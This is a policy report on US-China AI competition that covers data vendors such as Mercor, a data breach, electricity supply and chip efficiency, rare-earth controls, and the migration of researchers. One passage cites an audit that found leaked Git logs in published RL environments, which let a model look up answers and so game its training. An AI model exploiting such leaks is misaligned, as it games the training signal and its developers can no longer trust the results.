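According to Hovde (2025), *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on prepared data. One of the best-known suppliers is Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment service. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. On one project ifeng describes, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of grading criteria, and each task took hours.

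*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, with 91 percent coming from developers of large general-purpose models. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or more than $2 million a day. It also looks for existing, unpublished work. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor advertised for start-up founders who could give access to a large body of working code, and that a few founders accepted.

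Training on a small number of good tasks can clearly improve a model's performance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes a test in which Mercor trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. Mercor has an obvious interest in such results, and a gain on one benchmark doesn't show that the model improved at anything else.

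The tasks are also cheap compared with chips. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work. At that price, all 1,928 of Mercor's tasks would cost less than $3 million.

Huxiu estimates that China's data suppliers are six months to a year behind their American counterparts, but the Chinese companies are growing quickly. UniPat, which is less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba and ByteDance also run their own platforms, which pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $70) for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

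The quality is uneven. Huxiu reports that developers have blacklisted suppliers for very poor data, and that some sellers reportedly pay experts to vouch for machine-written examples. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) examined environments published by the electronics company Xiaomi and found that two thirds had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to a program, so a model could look up the answer instead of working it out. Good programming tasks are hard to make anywhere. When OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, it found serious faults in 59 percent of them.

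### American suppliers with Chinese customers

Forbes reported in August 2026 that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure is uncertain because it comes from two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data work and doesn't list training environments separately.

The evidence that this trade exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk named nine American suppliers in November and reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another supplier, Surge AI, did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Suppliers can adapt an environment and resell it, so a Chinese developer may benefit from work that an American customer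 paid for first.

Chinese customers matter much more to some suppliers than to others. They accounted for about 2 percent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, while the smaller company AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from them. Mercor wants more of this business, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year.

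Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised Mercor for the sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, wrote on 5 December that Scale does not sell data to Chinese developers and has turned down revenue as a result. Scale also works for the US military, so the policy probably helps it win military contracts.

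Congress has started to press the others to do the same. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, warned suppliers to stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. The code collected passwords until somebody noticed it a few hours later. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor and posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to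 Mercor's AI systems.

*Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* reports that about three terabytes of the stolen data were files such as video interviews and passport scans, and most of the rest was source code. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not confirmed the total the gang claimed or the full scope of the breach. The contractors have the clearest grievance, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions.

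It is much less clear whether any rival AI developer gained from the theft. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated whether its training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that training methods may also have leaked. That is plausible because, as Hovde explains, suppliers work so closely with developers that they learn which abilities a future model should have. Mercor does take some precautions, and a contractor told ifeng that managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

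The size of the theft doesn't show whether it included much training data, because 10,000 written tasks of 50 kilobytes each would take up only half a gigabyte. The price is ambiguous too. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors every day. That would have been a bargain if the data included much training data, but the thieves may have asked so little because it didn't.

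Suppliers can also expose their customers' plans without being hacked. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them.

### Which data a government could protect

Public text cannot be protected, but hospitals, manufacturers and armies can protect their records well. The Justice Department's rule already covers the large medical datasets that a Chinese company might try to buy. No similar rule covers American industrial data, but most manufacturers have their own reasons to keep it from competitors.

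The main choice is whether to restrict sales of made-to-order examples and environments. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026) argues that officials could stop these sales under existing law. A year earlier, Hovde thought that much of the trade lay outside BIS's authority, except where a dataset contained controlled technology or came with controlled software. Export law already restricts sales of unpublished environments to Z.ai because it is on the Entity List. To cover developers that aren't listed, BIS would have to list them or write a new control.

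A ban would probably delay Chinese developers by months at most. Chinese suppliers aren't far behind, and a ban would bring them new customers. Companies in other countries could also step in. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that Appen, an Australian supplier, is already doing increasing work for Chinese developers. But even a short delay could be worth it, because a ban would cost little. If the Forbes estimate is right, American suppliers would lose about $500 million a year, while Nvidia expected the H20 restrictions to cost it $8 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

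Better security at the suppliers is easier to justify, because it doesn't reduce sales or push Chinese customers towards other sellers. A developer gains little from guarding its own servers if a contractor keeps the same tasks on less secure ones. Kannegieter wants the government to share intelligence about threats with data suppliers, as the National Security Agency does with defence contractors. AI developers could also demand stricter security in their contracts, and Mercor would find it hard to refuse customers who provide nine tenths of its revenue.

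## Energy: electricity supply, power equipment and export rules

Countries use most of their electricity close to where they generate it. No power line runs between the United States and China, so neither can cut off the other's supply. Electricity matters to the dispute over chips mainly because a country with plenty of it can use less efficient chips, which need more power to do the same computation.

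### Running the same work on weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links so that they work almost like one large computer. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the CloudMatrix has five times as many chips.

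The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the speed and power use of each system. The lower half of the table scales these figures up to a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia racks and a Huawei cluster of equal speed. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, measured here on 16-bit numbers.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
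|---|---|---|
| Speed of one system | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Power draw of one system | 145 kilowatts | 559 kilowatts |
| Systems needed for 180,000 petaflops | 1,000 | 600 |
| Chips in those systems | 72,000 | 230,400 |
| Power draw of the cluster | 145 megawatts | 335 megawatts |

The Huawei cluster needs 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic, or 2.5 times according to Patel and colleagues. The extra 190 megawatts come to about 1.7 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $100 million a year, compared with about $3 billion to buy the 1,000 Nvidia racks.

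The chips are a much bigger problem for Huawei. This cluster would need more Ascend chips than the 200,000 that the head of BIS thought the company could make in 2025. Cheap power can't fix that shortage, although Chinese officials have used it to make the available chips more attractive. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

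Both companies have since announced newer machines, so the ratio may have changed. Huawei still relies on building large systems. Its Atlas 950 has 128 cabinets and takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*.

### Which country is short of power?

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and the United States about 4,400. ARI cites estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours that year and Chinese ones about 140. Data centres therefore used 4 or 5 percent of American electricity but less than 1.5 percent of China's.

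China is also building much faster. It added about 357 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024, while American developers added about 49 gigawatts of large-scale capacity of all kinds. Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's lead, because a solar farm produces far less over a year than a gas or nuclear plant of the same capacity. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, instead estimates how much electricity each country's new plants can generate. By its estimate, over the previous five years the United States had added about 90 terawatt-hours a year more than it needed to meet growing demand, while China had added over 400.

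At the CloudMatrix's power draw, 400 terawatt-hours would run about 31 million Ascend chips for a year, not counting cooling. That is more than a hundred times the BIS estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. The American surplus would run about 5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells several million chips a year, many of them to American companies, so the United States has much less spare electricity relative to its chip supply.

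The American surplus is probably shrinking too. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, from the International Energy Agency, forecasts that American electricity consumption will grow by close to 2 percent a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. The extra percentage point equals about 45 terawatt-hours a year, or half of the surplus that Rhodium found.

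Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and consumption at those built for AI rose 50 percent that year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November 2026 its projection was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Either figure means worldwide growth of about 100 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of China's annual electricity surplus.

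More efficient AI may not reduce electricity demand. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation and long reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Annual electricity totals hide local shortages. Much of China's wind and sunshine is in the north and west, far from the big eastern cities, and since 2022 the government has encouraged companies to build data centres there. A training run doesn't need to be near its users, so the distance is only an inconvenience. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that China's constraint was chips, not power, and nothing since then suggests otherwise.

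In the United States, some chips already sit idle for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock that it could not plug in. American developers are also short of chips, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Whether the shortage of power or of chips matters more varies from site to site.

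China's plentiful electricity makes chip controls more useful to Washington, because a Chinese company that got another 100,000 Nvidia chips could probably switch them on quickly. It would also make it more serious if the controls failed. If Chinese factories learn to produce millions of Ascend chips, the country will have the electricity to run them, and the chips' inefficiency won't matter much.

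### Waiting for a connection

A new data centre needs permission to draw power from the grid. The grid operator studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the load, and the developer may then wait years for upgrades. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in grid connection queues, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The total includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres, and many developers will never build their projects.

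AI sites put unusual pressure on these queues. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI projects with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the entire market's current peak demand, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

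Developers also can't get enough equipment. Every large site needs *transformers*, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and buyers often wait two to four years. The United States imports most of its supply. Eastmoney's *IEA预警电力需求急剧上升 未来数据中心供电模式和技术风向是啥* (2026) relayed a report in June that nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, partly because transformers, power supplies and batteries were scarce.

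Some American developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. A site that depends on its own plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and peaks, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, which makes this route slower than it looks.

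Gas plants also have trouble keeping up with rapid changes in AI chips' power demand. Thousands of chips start and finish the same calculation together, so a data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes on-site batteries as a critical technology because they absorb these swings while the turbines run steadily.

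Cutting data centres' power use at peak times is a cheaper way to connect more of them. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short during a few very hot or cold hours. Rhodium Group suggests that with cuts in those hours, the grid could take up to 100 gigawatts of new load, twice the combined size of the 93 AI projects, with little new capacity. An owner would lose some computing time, but far less than by waiting three years to open. ARI also recommends preparing sites with permits and power connections before a developer arrives, and the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told agencies to speed up reviews and find suitable federal land.

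The United States has less to gain from denying power equipment to China. China makes its own transformers, solar panels and batteries, and exports them in large numbers. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most large gas turbines, but China gets only about 3 percent of its electricity from gas. A ban on turbines would reduce Western manufacturers' sales and barely affect Chinese data centres.

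### Rare earths, gallium and batteries

Magnets, gallium and batteries are much better things for Beijing to withhold. Magnets containing small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium keep their strength when hot, so manufacturers use them in wind turbines, missiles and data-centre cooling equipment. Gallium is used in electronics that convert power efficiently for AI servers, and China produces nearly all the world's supply. China also makes most lithium-ion batteries, and the IEA expects data centres to hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

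China has often restricted these materials within days of new American controls on chips. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In late September 2025 BIS issued its rule on companies half-owned by blacklisted ones, and on 9 October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. The licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025, however, were a response to President Trump's tariffs.

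The October controls copied the American approach. They would have required a Chinese licence for some goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths, even if those metals made up only 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the buyer made advanced chips or developed AI with possible military uses. China paused these controls in November 2025 after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

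| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, some foreign-made goods, and some battery and graphite materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

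Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) rightly stresses that the April licensing requirements remain in force. They cover the metals that matter most for strong magnets, so Beijing can still slow shipments by delaying applications. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes a researcher who presents the two-month extension of the gallium suspension as a sign of goodwill, but such a short extension also means the controls could soon return.

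The United States suspended its ownership rule in return for China's pause, and that suspension also ends on 10 January. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that both governments formalised the extension before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

Beijing has already used its rare earths as leverage against the United States. In May 2025 Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of rare-earth magnets. Two months later the US government allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for those sales, so the magnets may not have been the deciding factor. But American officials should count this kind of retaliation among the drawbacks of chip controls, along with Nvidia's lost revenue.

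Rare earths do well on most of the tests for an input worth withholding. Withholding them would cost China little, because it earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting the metals and magnets. They do less well on dependence, at least for AI, because a data centre that already has its fans and pumps keeps running through an embargo, and companies can store several years' supply of a metal they use in tiny amounts. An embargo would first hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers, who could then press Washington to relax the chip rules.

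The threat also weakens as other suppliers appear. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that Chinese producers couldn't bankrupt it by selling cheaply. China's advantage in batteries may last longer, because replacing Chinese supply would require building a whole manufacturing industry rather than a few refineries.

### Attacks on the power supply

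A rival that can't withhold electricity might try to interrupt it. The IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones. In peacetime, the substation outside a data centre's fence may be an easier target than the data centre itself. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took 27 days. Hackers could also interrupt supply. American agencies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy companies and other critical services, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis.

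A short outage does little lasting harm. Data centres have batteries and generators, and developers regularly save a training run's progress, so they can restart from the last copy. Losing a large transformer is far worse if the replacement takes two years. If the 1,000 Nvidia racks cost $3 billion and have a useful life of five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million. A spare transformer costing a few million dollars would therefore pay for itself within a week of the first serious failure. Few other protective measures are as cheap, and a spare also helps after a storm.

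### Power abroad

Developers who can't get electricity at home can look for it abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Five gigawatts would run about 2.5 million chips at the power draw of a GB200 rack, so the Emirates would need roughly five years of imports to fill the site.

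*Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) warns that undemocratic countries with money, energy and quick permits could eventually build more AI computing power than the United States. It still supports working with the Gulf states, provided frontier training stays in the United States and its closest allies. Washington would otherwise have to choose between slower growth at home and data centres whose power, staff and surroundings another government controls. That government could demand better terms once the chips are installed, and a regional war could reach the site.

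Keeping training at home doesn't remove the risk, because a data centre abroad that serves users needs its own copy of the model's weights. A company could limit the damage by sending only older models abroad. It could also serve more users from home, where no foreign government can switch off its data centres. Rhodium Group points out that this work could be spread over smaller data centres wherever the grid has room. Ten sites of 100 megawatts are usually easier to connect than one of a gigawatt.

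## AI researchers: where they train, work and move

Unlike data centres, AI researchers can move to another country, and they take what they know with them. The United States has gained a great deal from such moves, because many researchers in its universities and AI companies grew up in China. But more Chinese researchers now spend their whole careers in China, and some who trained in the United States have returned.

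### Researchers, engineers and the wider workforce

"Talent" can mean three groups of people. The smallest invents new methods and decides which ones a laboratory should pursue. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University found that DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors, only 31 of whom worked on all seven. A larger group of engineers makes the methods work at scale. They keep thousands of chips busy, find faults that stop training runs and cut the cost of serving users. The wider workforce builds products with finished models, for example by adapting one to a hospital's records.

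In a year or two, a country can train people to build products. Engineers who can run frontier training have usually learned by taking part in it, which is possible at only a few companies. Losing these engineers, or the inventors of new methods, therefore does more damage than losing the same number of ordinary programmers.

Statistics often mix these groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States. The research company Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The two US figures are too far apart to cover the same group of people.

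Most studies of elite AI researchers look at people who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one submission in four or five. This is convenient because the names are public. But the 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, far more than the few hundred people who shape frontier models, and the list leaves out engineers who don't publish.

### What a new colleague brings

Tacit knowledge in AI research is know-how that nobody has fully written down, such as a sense of which small experiments predict the results of large ones and which promising ideas have already failed. A paper gives the settings that worked but seldom explains how the researchers found them, and a reader whose attempt fails may have nobody to ask.

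The sociologist Harry Collins reported in 1974 that none of the British laboratories he studied had managed to copy a new kind of gas laser from written sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had learned something essential from people who already knew how.

A company that hires an experienced researcher gets someone who can look at its chips, code and failed runs and suggest what to try next. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that her strategic worry would be the transfer of this expertise, such as knowing which research questions are most useful (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026).

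The best measurements of how returning scientists affect their colleagues come from sciences other than AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a study of more than 600,000 papers in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals. When scientists in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their own work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent three years later. All of them already had co-authors abroad, so ordinary international contact can't easily explain the gain.

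At a typical institution, one extra returnee was also associated with a 17 percent improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. That figure is less convincing, because improving departments may attract more returnees. The benefits were also weak or absent in the life sciences, and some may have come from knowing how to get into elite journals. But AI laboratories seem likely to benefit in a similar way, since so much of their work depends on practical judgement.

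A researcher's judgement about what to try stays useful much longer than their knowledge of specific training settings. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023, for example, knows which settings worked then, but most of those are now obsolete.

### Where top researchers study and work

The Paulson Institute, an American organisation that promotes ties with China, carried out the first of these studies. It randomly picked 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019 and traced the education and employers of their 675 authors, treating the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. It repeated the study for 2022.

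The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, follows just over 10,000 of the NeurIPS 2025 authors from first degree to current employer. It uses the career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission site (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

| Share of top researchers | 2019, Paulson | 2022, Paulson | 2022, Ma and Yang | 2025, Ma and Yang |
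|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Almost half | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | About 18% | Not given | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |

China's rise comes almost entirely from people it educated. In 2025, 69 percent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Those who worked in China made up about 39 percent of all the top researchers (0.57 × 0.69), so people with first degrees from elsewhere accounted for only about 2 of China's 41 percentage points. Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreigners generous grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved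 the other way.

The United States relies far more on immigrants. It keeps 89 percent of the top researchers who start there, but they are so few that they make up only about a third of those working in the country. The share of top researchers in America who were educated in China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

The same figures show that many Chinese researchers still work abroad. Those with first degrees from China who worked elsewhere made up about 20 percent of the 2022 group and 18 percent of the 2025 group. The conference grew a great deal between those years, so their number almost certainly increased. American institutions probably have more than twice as many NeurIPS authors as in 2019, though their share is smaller.

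Secrecy may also make the American decline look larger than it is. Leading American companies publish less than they used to, and researchers who stop publishing drop out of these samples even if they haven't moved. Stanford HAI found that companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, although they build nearly all the notable models. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 data, and Peking University and Tsinghua University now lead, but some of that change must reflect what Google chooses to publish.

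China leads the United States in training researchers. It awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. It has also added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* An American government can do little about this except try to attract some of the graduates.

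### Why most stay while fewer arrive

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed individual researchers instead of comparing conferences. In Paulson's 2019 sample, 100 authors had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

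This is strong evidence that there was no mass departure before 2026. The sample was only 100 people, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, but even 79 percent is high after six years of visa trouble and accusations of spying. The result is slightly too favourable because Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed.

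The AI Index figures look much worse. Stanford HAI reports that the American net flow of AI authors and inventors (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are twelve-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly figures, so the net gain would have fallen from about 3,900 people a year to about 300. The summary page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), describes an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of people moving to the United States. That wording is misleading because the net flow also falls when more people leave.

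The data also exclude talent in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and America. They do suggest that America's difficulty in attracting researchers extends well beyond Chinese ones.

Retention can stay high while arrivals fall, because the two concern different people. Suppose 1,000 top Chinese researchers work in the United States and 2.3 percent leave each year, roughly the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. If 100 new ones arrive every year, the group grows by 77 a year. If only ten arrive, it shrinks by 13, even though the researchers already there are as likely to stay as before. Such a decline is slow, and a study of people who were already in the country in 2019 can't show it.

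Retention may also be weakening slightly. Among Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in any science or engineering subject, the share still in the United States five years later has fallen from over 90 percent in the early 2000s to about 83 percent.

### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Hoover researchers Zegart and Johnston traced the past employers and universities of the 223 people who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, a successful Chinese company. They extended the study to seven papers in June 2026.

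Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper. So China can produce frontier researchers who have never worked or studied abroad, and no American visa or security rule could have prevented this.

The 80 authors with some American experience were cited most, averaging 4,108 citations each. In the original study, 63 percent of those with American ties had spent just one year in the United States, so American universities probably account for only part of their skills.

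The study found that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because DeepSeek hires in China, and a sample of its authors is bound to include many people who returned and almost none who took jobs at Google or Meta. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10 percent is a much better estimate of how often established researchers go back, while Hoover's figures are better for judging how much a leading Chinese laboratory depends on returnees.

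### Yang Zhilin and the limits of averages

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after only four years. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him and that he could have had postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive suggested Apple's Beijing office instead, according to ifeng's summary of a Bloomberg article.

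Yang founded Moonshot in 2023. By the summer of 2026 investors valued it at $35 billion, and its Kimi K3 had come within months of the leading American models. The retention figures count him as one departure in 100, the same as a researcher who left to teach. The other returnees were also unusually accomplished, and included another company founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. Losing 10 percent of the people could therefore mean losing a much larger share of the group's ability.

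Yang is a dramatic example partly because his success is now well known. Nobody could have confidently picked him out in 2019, and the 87 who stayed include people of similar importance, three of whom founded American start-ups. Exceptional people also move the other way. At Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, Kaiming He helped invent ResNet, a network design that influenced nearly all later models. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and works part-time for Google DeepMind.

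A more generous visa might not have kept Yang from leaving. His supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted never trying to start his own company, and Chinese investors were ready to back him. Immigration policy can make it easier for founders to stay, but some may still prefer to leave.

### Recent returns from American laboratories

The best-known recent returnee to China is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, as KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* recounts. Another researcher with the same name left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Anyone who counts returnees by matching names in news reports could easily confuse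 the two.

There seems to be no reliable count of researchers who have gone from American AI companies to China. Times Higher Education reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts in the first eight months of 2026, but they came from all fields. Bloomberg cites Chinese government figures that 570,600 students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. Those numbers cover all subjects and countries, and most of the students who came back had presumably just finished a course. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas estimated that 30 percent of the AI researchers around him were going home, but that may be true only of the people he knows.

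The reasons researchers give for moving are easier to establish than the number who move. Chinese companies now offer frontier work, which few did ten years ago, and some give engineers shares to keep them. Silicon Valley companies still often pay two or three times as much, but Lee points out that many of their Chinese employees feel shut out of senior jobs. For others, family matters more. One MIT-trained researcher said he had joined Z.ai because his wife was in China.

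Chip controls may help American companies keep researchers, because a researcher in Beijing usually has less computing power for experiments. But the controls can also lead researchers to choose Chinese companies over American ones. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia, in the article KrASIA republished, about a rumour that Microsoft's Beijing staff couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. The student thought that, if this was true, it made more sense to join a Chinese company straight away.

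### Visas and the $103,265 fee

Chinese students began to face long visa delays in 2018. At the same time, the first Trump administration was investigating academics with Chinese ties for espionage, though many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the government. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military technology programme. CSET later estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Ma wants Washington to repeal the order.

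In 2025 the second Trump administration began revoking the visas of some Chinese students with ties to their government. That September it imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions. A federal judge ruled the payment unlawful in June 2026. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265, this time to recover the cost of running the immigration system. The public had until 24 September to comment, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

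The proposed fee would apply to petitions under the annual cap, about 85,000 a year. Universities and non-profit research organisations would be exempt, according to Xinhua's August 2026 report on the proposal, so a professor's laboratory could still hire a Chinese postdoctoral researcher without paying the fee. A company hiring the same person would usually have to pay it. The earlier charge largely spared foreign graduates already in the country, but the new one would not.

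A fee of $103,265 is a minor expense for a company offering a star researcher several million dollars. It could even help such companies, because each of their petitions has a better chance of getting one of the limited places if other employers drop out. The fee would matter much more to a start-up hiring its first engineers, or to a new graduate whom an employer considers good but not exceptional. The United States is therefore likely to lose more of the engineers who make large systems work than of the famous researchers.

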